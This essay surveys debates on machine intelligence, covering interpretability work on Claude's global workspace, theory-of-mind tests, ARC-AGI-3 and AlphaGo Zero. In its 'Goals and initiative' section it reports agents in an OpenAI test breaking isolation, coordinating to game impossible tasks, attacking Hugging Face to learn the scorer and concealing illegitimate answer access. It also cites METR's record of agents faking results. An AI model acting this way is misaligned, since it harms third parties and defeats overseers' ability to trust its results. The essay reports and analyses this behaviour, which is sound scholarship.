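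Critics can make the opposite mistake of accepting only an emotion that nobody can explain. Turing noticed that explaining how a machine could do one of the things on his list seldom impressed anyone, because the method had to be mechanical and so seemed rather base. But an engineer has to understand a mechanism at least partly to build it, so the critics' demand is impossible to meet.

Anat Ringel Raveh and Boaz Tamir also hoped to build more human-like machines. In their 2019 article for the special issue, on the evolution from *Homo sapiens* to "Robo sapiens", they predicted that a few more steps in AI would produce machines flexible enough to behave like people. They considered the role of the body in human thought one of AI's main challenges and an opportunity for research.

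### Strange intelligence

The AI that arrived a few years later resembled people in conversation but was odd in other ways. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, try to describe it without treating human abilities as the standard. Like Legg and Hutter, the two philosophers define intelligence as a capacity to achieve goals in environments, and they add that it must work by using information. But they don't think it can be reduced to a single number without arbitrary choices. Each of the two agents above, for example, does better in some environments, so which one ranks higher depends on how those environments are weighted.

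Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". An intelligence is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. They acknowledge that the terms depend on who is judging. Most people find a dog more familiar than an octopus, and an AI, which did not evolve and does not need to eat, stranger than either.

A strange intelligence may do some things far better than any person but make mistakes that hardly anyone would make. Susan Schneider calls these "savant" systems and thinks they could overtake people in many ways without ever going through a human-like stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, but caution that much of the autistic community finds the concept of savant syndrome, which the name echoes, deeply problematic.

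Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example of a strange mistake is a program that mislabels a photograph after a change too small for a person to notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that these programs were responding consistently to features of the image that people can't see. They add that optical illusions fool people in ways that might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, yet nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

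If they are right, we can infer little about the limits of AI from the signal that software overlooked at LIGO. By the same argument, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high IQ score or, presumably, from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Someone could excuse every failure by calling it strange. Chilson and Schwitzgebel avoid this problem by claiming only that a single failure, or a small range of failures, proves nothing by itself. They accept that a system that failed at most things would have little general intelligence, though they think there is no exact point at which a system starts to count as generally intelligent.

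Braga and Logan could use this argument to support their remark about apples and oranges, but not their conclusion that machines can never exceed human intelligence, because a system that did better than people at every task would rank above them no matter how anyone weighted the tasks. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider such a system unlikely as long as machines and brains work so differently, but their prediction could be wrong.

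### The claim that human-level AI is already here

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. Erika Johnson, who described the article for their university, reports that they consider three levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: basic literacy and adequate conversation; expert performance, such as a gold medal at an olympiad or PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two, and that few people reach the third.

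The evidence for the lowest level is strong. Johnson mentions a March 2025 study in which Turing test judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, much more often than they picked the actual humans.

Chen and colleagues try to separate what intelligence requires from what people happen to have evolved. They say intelligence doesn't require perfection or a brain like ours. In their view it doesn't require the ability to move either, since Stephen Hawking did physics while communicating almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also think it doesn't require autonomy, and compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. They therefore accept that models don't choose their aims independently, but claim that models are an independent kind of intelligence.

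The example is a little unfortunate, because the Greeks believed that the priestess at Delphi passed on the words of Apollo, which would make her a medium.

In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a philosophy news site, Will Conner suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations, and complained that the Oracle example asserts the opposite without arguing for it. Daniel Story noticed that the article first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, and later dismisses the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". If the standard is what people can do, it is already anthropocentric, and controlling a body might well be one of the tasks.

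The philosopher Tim Maudlin raised a more basic objection in the same discussion. A machine that only looked up its replies in a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. So intelligence can't consist in good output, even if no such table would fit in the universe. Maudlin therefore thinks it reasonable, rather than biased, to demand more evidence from a computer than from a person. Similarly, a shopper who can normally recognise fruit at a glance should look harder after learning that the shop also sells convincing imitations.

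This is a serious problem for Legg and Hutter, whose formula would give a suitable table a high score. Wang and colleagues can deal with it, because a table that already contains every answer never has to adapt. The objection applies less clearly to language models. Claude could not have looked up its improved bound on the zeros of the zeta function, because nobody had found it before. Maudlin writes that language models prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output without being larger than the universe, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point at issue.

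In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in Nature, Vannacci (2026) argues that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as black boxes and judge both by their output. He says we credit people with intelligence because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we can explain what language models do because we know they work by statistically predicting text. He would accept a claim of machine intelligence only if the known mechanism could not fully account for the machine's behaviour.

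This requirement is too strict, because people would not stop being intelligent if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely. The argument also exaggerates what anyone knows about the models. "Predicting text" describes the task in the first stage of training, but it doesn't explain how a model got from one line of a proof to the next, much as "natural selection" doesn't explain how Einstein arrived at relativity. Leon Bergen, one of the four authors, told Johnson that researchers have built very capable systems but "do not understand why we were successful".

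Another letter to Nature, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, objects that tests of behaviour may reward matching patterns instead of reasoning about causes. This is a better objection because it could be tested by giving models causal problems unlike any they have seen. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, an essay in Catholic World Report, argues that we must settle what intelligence is before asking how we could tell whether a machine has it. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question itself.

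### Agency without intelligence

Chen and colleagues consider language models intelligent but not autonomous. The philosopher Luciano Floridi holds nearly the opposite view and describes AI as a new form of agency that works without any intelligence. By agency he means the ability to interact with surroundings, act without direct outside control and change behaviour in response to results. He thinks engineers have separated success at a task from the intelligence a person would need for it, as they did with the dishwasher, which cleans plates without any understanding of them.

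Floridi's reading fits agents that book flights and run experiments better than the comparison with an oracle does. It also lets him acknowledge that these systems are powerful without attributing minds to them. But it raises the awkward question of how much a machine would have to do before he would call it intelligent. If no achievement would be enough, then describing a machine as "without intelligence" gives us no information about what it can do.

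David Chalmers, who helped develop the idea of the extended mind, has proposed a test for disputes that may be about words. The two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree. Without the word "intelligence", Floridi could agree with Chen and colleagues that people gave Claude the problem, that Claude found a new bound with almost no help, and that this does not prove it felt anything. Much of their dispute would disappear, as would much of the dispute between Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence by results, and Braga and Logan, who include love and humour.

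People would still disagree over whether a machine's success in familiar cases is a good reason to trust it in unfamiliar ones, and over how to treat it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that intelligence may matter morally only because it usually goes with other things, such as the capacity to feel, and that a strange intelligence might lack those things. An AI's score on Legg and Hutter's formula would be little help to a court deciding whether a company may delete it.

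Floridi also makes a testable claim about why AI succeeds. He believes that people increasingly arrange the world to suit their machines, as when a warehouse puts barcodes on its shelves and clear lanes on its floor so that simple robots can find their way. If this is the main reason AI succeeds, the robots should do badly in a cluttered attic that nobody has prepared for them. If they do as well there as in the warehouse, his explanation will need revising, whether or not he calls them intelligent.

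## Whether the attributes machines are said to lack limit what they can do

A missing attribute limits what a machine can do only if some task requires it and nothing else in the machine can do the same job. One can therefore test each attribute on Braga and Logan's list by asking whether machines lack it and whether lacking it makes them fail at any task.

Many of the attributes, like toothache, involve a feeling as well as a function. An experiment can establish whether a robot steps back from a cliff edge, and sometimes what inside it caused this, but not whether the robot was afraid.

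### A shared workspace

Braga and Logan took one of their most specific claims, that machines lack a global workspace, from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed the global workspace theory in 1988. In his theory, the brain is a collection of specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which mostly work separately and unconsciously. A thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to all of them, so that the person can talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

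In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic reported something similar in Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers at every position in the text. The list in the final layer determines the next word. To find out what an earlier list disposes the model to say, they measured how small changes to it affect the final one:

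J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

- h_ℓ,t is the list of numbers at layer ℓ and position t.
- h_final,t′ is the list in the final layer, at the same position or a later one.
- The fraction is a table of rates of change. It gives the effect of each number in the earlier list on each number in the final one.
- The average runs over positions and over a thousand texts. It removes effects that are peculiar to one text.

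Gurnee and colleagues use a tool they call the Jacobian lens. It multiplies an earlier list by J_ℓ, then converts the result into words as the model does with its final layer. This gives a ranking of the words the model is disposed to produce.

When Claude reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps like this produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time on 50 similar questions.

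A workspace should also make one piece of information available for many purposes. Replacing "France" with "China" shifted Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent toward those for China. Across a wider range of subjects, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled their strength. Either the information is shared only some of the time or the lens captures only part of the sharing.

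Interfering with the workspace affected some tasks and not others. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. Claude then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed the ten most active concepts at every position. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but under the heaviest suppression its accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero.

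So Braga and Logan were right that a workspace matters for reasoning, but wrong to think that machines can't have anything like one.

Dehaene has also changed his assessment. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark because it gives their workspace theory a testable mechanistic form. They are most interested in the fact that training produced the workspace without anyone designing it. They also list differences between Claude and the brain. The brain keeps a thought active through loops between its regions, whereas Claude's network passes information forward through its layers once for each word. The lens finds about 25 active words at a time, which seem to form around six separate ideas, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

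Anthropic built the model, ran the study and, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, invited the commentary. Dehaene acknowledges using Claude to help with the first draft. Outsiders can check at least some of the work, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model anyone can download.

### Theory of mind

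A theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. Braga and Logan cite the psychologist Eldar Shafir for the claim that a computer can never have one. On this view, people acquire a theory of mind by realising that others think as they do, and a computer doesn't think as people do. But predicting a mind doesn't require resembling it, since a shepherd can usually tell what his dog is about to do even though he and the dog think differently.

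The classic test of theory of mind uses a story about a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. To predict where Sally will look, one has to distinguish her belief from the facts. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 and two other models with 1,907 people on a range of theory-of-mind tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better at false beliefs, irony and hints. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, such as when a visitor insults the curtains without knowing that her hostess has just bought them.

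That failure came from excessive caution. GPT-4 gave no definite answer on whether the visitor knew, but when the researchers asked which was more likely, it was nearly always right. Another model, Llama 2, seemed to beat people at this test, but mainly because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, whatever the story.

The usual objection is that models have read many stories like Sally's and match the pattern. Tomer Ullman showed in 2023 how this could happen. In a standard version of the test, a woman finds a closed bag labelled "chocolate" that actually contains popcorn, and the right answer is that she expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 still said she expected chocolate.

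Strachan and colleagues had written new stories to guard against memorised answers, but the stories were of a familiar type, so the objection still partly applies. *SimpleToM* (2024), by Gu and colleagues, reports a subtler weakness. In one example, Mary picks up a sealed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside. Several models correctly answered that Mary was unaware of the mould, but predicted that she would complain about it instead of paying. *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), by Riemer and colleagues, similarly distinguishes answering questions about another agent from adapting to it. It reports that some leading open models were good at the first and poor at the second, even with very predictable partners.

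These failures would limit a machine in practice, because a negotiator who can describe the other side's beliefs but doesn't act on them will get a bad deal. But companies have since replaced the models that failed. A better test for current systems would be whether they use what they infer about other minds without being asked about them, and OpenAI accidentally ran something close to this test in July 2026.

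### Goals and initiative

Braga and Logan argue that nothing is rewarding to a computer, so it has no motivation and will show no initiative unless a person instructs it. They quote the linguist N. J. Enfield, who wrote that "machines comply, but they don't cooperate".

OpenAI tested how well its agents could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, and mistakes in the test made many of their tasks impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what happened next on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Those with impossible tasks looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. Roughly 700 agents went on to attack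 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Nobody had told the agents to talk to each other or organise. One of them became a coordinator and, while it was active, handed out about a tenth of all the assignments. Others risked their own scores by running experiments to gather information for the group. This behaviour is hard to describe as compliance without cooperation.

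The agents also used something like a theory of mind. They expected the scorer to read each agent's work record and disqualify any agent that had seen its answer illegitimately, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look. This required them to track what other agents had seen and predict what the scorer would conclude from it. They were wrong about the scorer, because OpenAI apparently hadn't included that check, but they acted consistently on their beliefs about it.

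It is less clear whether the agents were independent in their aims. People had set up the test and made a passing score the measure of success. The agents themselves added intermediate goals, such as recruiting helpers and finding out how the scorer worked. The simplest explanation is therefore that they had been trained to get good scores and pursued that objective much further than anyone wanted. A sales team rewarded only for signed contracts can go too far in the same way.

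This explanation fits the agents that took risks for the group less well, since an agent that cared only about its own score should have left the risks to others. But some of them believed they had already seen too much and would fail anyway, so they had little to lose. Training may also have made them helpful to anyone who asked. Neither possibility requires the agents to have had a goal entirely their own.

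Even so, the incident weakens the inference that a system with no purpose of its own will show no initiative. An objective supplied by people was enough to produce planning, recruitment and persistence over several days. The people at Hugging Face had to deal with an attack even if the system did not meet Deacon's requirement that the goal matter to the system itself.

The incident gives more support to what Braga and Logan say about wisdom and judgement. Wijk and colleagues report that agents joined the attack although they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks. The LessWrong version of the report quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and declined to take part, so the others' behaviour was not inevitable. Poor judgement did not make the agents less capable of attacking a company, but it made them unsafe to leave alone with a hard problem, which limits their usefulness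 in practice.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied partly on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. But this case isn't the only evidence for the broad pattern. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of a test environment or faked results.

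### Games without instructions

Braga and Logan discounted AlphaGo Zero's success because a game has fixed, known rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) presents a test that removes part of this advantage. The test consists of small video games that the foundation built from scratch. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few keys and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning.

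The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that the games would depend only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist and some pursue goals. They also checked that the games differed, and regarded two as probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. A million random moves should not be enough to win any level except each game's easy first one.

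A system's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, so one that wins by trying everything scores badly. Thinking between moves doesn't count as an action. In the foundation's tests, people could solve all the games, most of them within a few minutes.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best at launch | 0.50% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
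| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows the game to the model, carries out its moves and manages the record of what has happened. One picture has 4,096 cells, so the record of a long game soon becomes very large, and the harness controls how much of it the model can still see. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, while the Provider Adapter harness let Astra use features that OpenAI had designed for managing that record. The two scores came out on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't reflect progress over time.

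The foundation uses 62.7 per cent to compare Astra with other models, which seems right, since a student who brings notes to an exam has an advantage over one who doesn't. The higher figure is more relevant to what machines can do at all. The 37-point gap suggests that much of Astra's trouble under the Standard harness came from keeping track of a long game rather than working out its rules.

In March, a score below 1 per cent would have looked like good evidence that machines fail when nobody tells them the rules, but six months later it was evidence only about the models of March. A high score doesn't fully answer Braga and Logan either. The games have fixed rules and their designers chose how to win, so the player discovers a goal instead of choosing one. Inferring the hidden rules of a game also differs from what Einstein did, which was to give up an assumption about time that other physicists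 took for granted.

Training could also have made the games less new to Astra than they were meant to be. The foundation believes something like this happened with its two earlier tests, which used puzzles on coloured grids. Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in those puzzles, although its instructions never mentioned which number stood for which colour. The foundation keeps the games it uses for scoring private, but a developer could still generate huge numbers of similar small games and train a model on them.

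### Emotion

Braga and Logan argue that a computer without emotions lacks the drive that intelligence needs. They complain that Watson, the IBM computer that beat the champion of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, neither knew that it had won nor celebrated, but celebrating would not have improved its answers. Their better evidence is Marsh's patient, who couldn't make decisions without emotions.

In an experiment that bears on this case, Gurnee and colleagues showed Claude a series of choices between A and B that ended with A, and told it that the last outcome had made it either happy or sad. Claude had to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch, then reply with one letter. After a happy outcome, the lens showed words such as "repeat" and Claude chose A. After a sad one, it showed "switch" and Claude chose B. When the researchers swapped the corresponding patterns, Claude's choices reversed.

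Claude could therefore use a good or bad outcome to make a decision, which is roughly what the patient could not do. But the researchers supplied the words "happy" and "sad" and told Claude to think about switching. Claude may have used "sad" as information, much as anyone would on hearing that a stranger had been disappointed.

Concepts of emotion also appear in the workspace without such prompting. In safety tests, the lens showed signs of panic even when Claude's answers expressed none. When Claude failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have, the word "damn" appeared. Dehaene and Naccache also cite Sofroniew and colleagues' *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) as evidence that emotional intensity in Claude varies continuously. These patterns register how things are going, which is part of what Wang and colleagues designed the emotion mechanism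 in NARS to do, but in Claude they came from training.

Haladjian and Montemayor (2016), in *Artificial consciousness and the consciousness-attention dissociation*, accept that simulated intelligence may be real intelligence but deny that simulated emotion can ever be real emotion. They predict that the lack of real emotion will be a substantial obstacle for AI, because human moral reasoning depends on empathy. If they are right about emotion, AI should have trouble with work that depends on understanding how other people feel.

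Persuasion is work of this kind, and machines are very good at it. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the June 2026 preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The result makes that prediction less plausible but doesn't refute it, since giving money to a good cause is not necessarily against the giver's interests.

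A fraudster can read people's feelings accurately without sharing them. The persuasion study is therefore good evidence that persuading people doesn't require feeling emotion, but it isn't evidence that AI has the concern for others that makes empathy valuable.

Braga and Logan also thought that a smart judge could easily unmask a machine by asking whether it had ever been in love, or what the happiest moment of its life had been. The judges who usually took GPT-4.5 for the human were free to ask such questions. Braga and Logan call the Turing test a magician's trick because a machine has to invent its answers, but they expected the trick to fail.

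### Humour

Braga and Logan argue that humour comes from combining things that don't normally go together, and that a computer would neither recognise nor create such combinations. They infer that a computer also lacks imagination. But they describe humour more as a sign of intelligence than a requirement for it, so by their own account a machine that never joked could still be good at everything else.

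The early evidence on joking was mixed. Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke 1,008 times in 2023, and more than 90 per cent of the replies were versions of the same 25 jokes. In *How funny is ChatGPT?* (2024), Drew Gorenz and Norbert Schwarz asked ordinary Americans and ChatGPT to complete the same comic prompts, such as inventing a new meaning for an acronym. Other people rated the results without knowing who had written them, and ChatGPT outscored between 63 and 87 per cent of the human writers, depending on the task. In a second study, readers found ChatGPT's headlines about as funny as those from *The Onion*, a professional satirical newspaper.

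The two results are compatible because a model asked for "a joke" is likely to give the most common one, whereas a model given a specific prompt has to produce something that fits. Gorenz and Schwarz's experiment contradicts the claim that a computer can't create funny incongruities, though it used short pieces of text and an old model, and being funnier than most people without comedy training is a modest achievement. As Gorenz and Schwarz pointed out, ChatGPT's success suggests that enjoying humour isn't necessary for producing it.

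### Meaning

The philosopher John Searle offered the best-known argument that computers don't understand anything. In 1980 he imagined himself locked in a room with an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he can't read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rulebook lists in response, and passes them back. The answers are so good that the people outside think he knows Chinese, but he understands none of it. Searle argued that a computer does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

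Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which Searle is only a part. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. His critics can say that he would then contain a second system that does understand it. The two sides have repeated versions of this exchange ever since.

Searle's argument is about whether a machine has a mind. It gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at anything, because Searle assumes that the machine's answers are perfect. If he is right, a machine could run a hospital without understanding a word, and nobody could tell from the results.

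In "Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning", her 2019 article for the special issue, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that AI systems make mistakes people would not because they don't understand the situations they deal with. One of her examples was a translation program that turned "I put the pig in the pen" into a French sentence about a pig in a writing instrument. Programs that answered questions about a document went wrong when someone added an irrelevant sentence to it. A program that had mastered a video game failed when someone shifted the paddle's position slightly.

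Current language models handle the pig example correctly because they take the rest of the sentence into account. Gurnee and colleagues found some of the machinery that may be responsible. When they suppressed the workspace while Claude read ordinary documents, Claude still wrote fluently, but its predictions no longer reflected context such as the topic of a medical paper or the historical setting of a speech. Topic and setting are examples of what McLuhan called the ground, and Braga and Logan had written that a computer "has no idea of the ground or the context".

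Irrelevant sentences caused models trouble for longer. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to school mathematics problems, such as that five of the kiwis in a count were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five, and the accuracy of some fell by up to 65 per cent. A game-playing program that needs its paddle in the usual place would make no progress in ARC-AGI-3, so Astra's score is a large advance even allowing for possible practice.

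Mitchell doubted that larger networks and more data would be enough by themselves to overcome the barrier. The ARC Prize Foundation's findings partly support her. Models that had learned only to predict text scored very low on its first test, however large they were, and as of March 2026 the newest such models still did poorly. Scores rose when developers also got models to reason at length before answering.

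If a machine stops making the mistakes that Mitchell described, it may have begun to understand, or it may no longer need to. Some evidence from inside the models favours the first explanation. Dehaene and Naccache mention a language model that learned chess only from written records of games, yet formed an internal picture of the board and an estimate of its opponent's playing strength. Someone following Searle's rulebook would need no such picture. Searle could reply that the picture is just more symbols, but then any further success or failure at chess would be irrelevant to whether the model understands.

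### Felt experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness. It normally wrote about thinking and feeling, but when they suppressed part of the workspace, its narration became detached and mechanical. Its descriptions of other people changed in the same way. For example, it described a person waiting by the telephone for dreadful news in something like an event log. The workspace evidently helps Claude to write about experience, which a novelist can do for characters who never existed. The change in Claude's narration therefore doesn't show that it had been reporting real experiences and then lost them.

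People who agree about the experiments can still disagree about experience because they start from different theories. Dehaene and Naccache hold that to be conscious of something is for it to enter the workspace, "nothing more, nothing less". They don't conclude that Claude is conscious in the way people are, and they think it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. But they expect the apparent mystery of experience to disappear once scientists understand the processing in enough detail. They also expect others to argue that the theory must be false because Claude has a workspace and obviously feels nothing.

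Haladjian and Montemayor think experience is essentially biological. They allow that a machine might one day speak and reason as competently as a person, but say it would have no moral standing if it felt nothing. On that view, switching off such a machine would wrong nobody.

Dehaene and Naccache have suggested giving Claude versions of the tests used to look for consciousness in people. In one test, people learn to connect two events, but if the events are a second or two apart, they learn the connection only when they are conscious of it. The rough equivalent for Claude is a series of word lists in which any list that begins with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing the workspace spoiled Claude's prediction of the last word when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache find this very promising. Haladjian and Montemayor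 could accept the result and call it access consciousness, which they have never denied to machines.

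## Whether machine ability depends on human knowledge

Nobody designed the workspace in Claude, but it formed while the model was learning to predict text that people had written. A critic can accept everything Anthropic found and still trace Claude's abilities back to those people. This argument wouldn't work against a machine that had learned nothing from anyone. How close a machine comes to that depends on what people gave it, which may include:

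- examples of people doing the task, such as records of expert games
- the rules, or a simulator that applies them
- a reward, meaning some measure of success
- problems to work on
- the hardware and the design of the program

Every machine has needed people to design it, but that is weak evidence that its ability depends on human knowledge, since people didn't design their own brains either. Of the things people provide, examples matter most, because they contain knowledge of how to do the task well. By contrast, the rules of Go fit on one page, and a beginner who reads them still has almost no idea how to win.

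### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, four games to one. It had first learned to predict the moves in about 30 million positions from human games, and improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, skipped the human games and learned only by playing against itself. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) describe a long-standing ambition to reach superhuman performance "with no human input".

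AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. For any position, the network gives each possible move a probability p and estimates the result as a number v between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The network starts with random settings, so its first guesses are worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, improved them by repeating four steps:

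1. Before each move, the program explores 1,600 lines of play. At each position along a line, it picks the move with the highest value of Q + U. Q is the average result found so far beyond that move. U is a bonus, roughly proportional to p/(1 + N), where N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The bonus favours moves the network likes and shrinks as the search tries them.
2. When a line reaches a new position, the network estimates the result there, and the program updates Q for every move that led to it.
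3. The program makes a move, favouring those the search tried most often, and then does the same for the other side until the game ends. The rules determine the winner, which gives a result z of 1 or −1.
4. Training brings p closer to π, the share of the search that each move received, and brings v closer to z. Apart from a small technical term, it does this by reducing (z − v)² − Σ π log p.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 per cent and move B only 10 per cent, but the search finds that A loses a group of stones six moves later. The search might then use 1,200 of its 1,600 lines to examine B. Training raises the network's probability for B towards 75 per cent, so in a similar position the network favours B from the start and the search can look further ahead. The network's mistakes don't simply reinforce themselves, because the rules determine the winner, whatever the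 network's estimates.

| Opponent | How the opponent learned | AlphaGo Zero's training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Human games, then self-play | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | Human games and hand-designed features, then self-play | 40 days, 29 million games, with a larger network | 89–11 |

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but within a day AlphaGo Zero was beating it. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard human opening sequences and later dropped some of them for its own variations. It was slow to learn ladders, which are simple chases across the board that human beginners learn almost immediately.

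People still supplied the rules, the scoring, the design of the network and search, and the knowledge that a Go board looks the same when rotated or reflected. DeepMind's later programs did without some of this. AlphaZero used one design for Go, chess and shogi, and according to *Learning to Play* (2026) it slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero without using the board's symmetries. MuZero (2019) was not given most of the rules and learned to predict the consequences of moves, though its makers still told it which moves were legal in the actual position and who had won.

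In chess, AlphaZero played Stockfish, a program that at the time judged positions using methods written by human programmers. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. Critics thought the conditions of the first match were unfair to Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6 because it judged positions better.

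### Whether Go is too closed to matter

Logan and Braga called AlphaGo Zero's success perhaps "the biggest challenge" to their scepticism, but discounted it because a game, unlike life, is a closed system.

Self-play depends on special conditions, namely a simulator that is never wrong and a clear result at the end of each attempt. A doctor cannot treat the same patient five million times, and people may not agree afterwards on whether the treatment was the best one.

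Go is a closed game with fixed rules, which explains why AlphaGo Zero could learn it without human examples. That doesn't make the program's knowledge any less real, or explain why it surpassed human players. People have studied Go under the same rules for more than two thousand years and never reached the standard that the program reached in 40 days.

A better objection is that self-play can leave gaps even in a closed system, because a program that only plays itself gets little practice at positions that neither side would normally allow. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a very strong Go program that learned mainly from self-play, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe. The attacking program was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat, and one of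 the researchers learned the trick and beat top programs without a computer's help.

Braga and Logan's distinction also conflates having fixed rules with having results that a computer can check. Mathematics is open in their sense because mathematicians keep inventing new concepts, such as zero, their own example. Yet Lean can check a proof about any concept that someone defines precisely. A computer can similarly test whether a new program works. The conditions that let AlphaGo Zero learn therefore exist well beyond board games, though not in writing novels or bringing up children.

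### From human text to checkable answers

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models start by learning from an enormous number of human examples. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tested how much a model could learn after that stage without further examples. To create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it took a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model received no worked solutions during this training, only rewards for getting the final answer right and for setting out its work in the required format.

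For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and the training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the average is 0.25. The right answer is 0.75 above average, so the steps in it become more likely, and those in the other three become slightly less likely. If all four are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. So the method can only build on what the model already gets right occasionally.

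On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school pupils, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. Its answers also became longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. DeepSeek presented the rechecking as something the model had learned by itself, but Zichen Liu and colleagues soon found that the base model already did it sometimes. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek began the training of R1, the version meant for public use, with several thousand readable examples.

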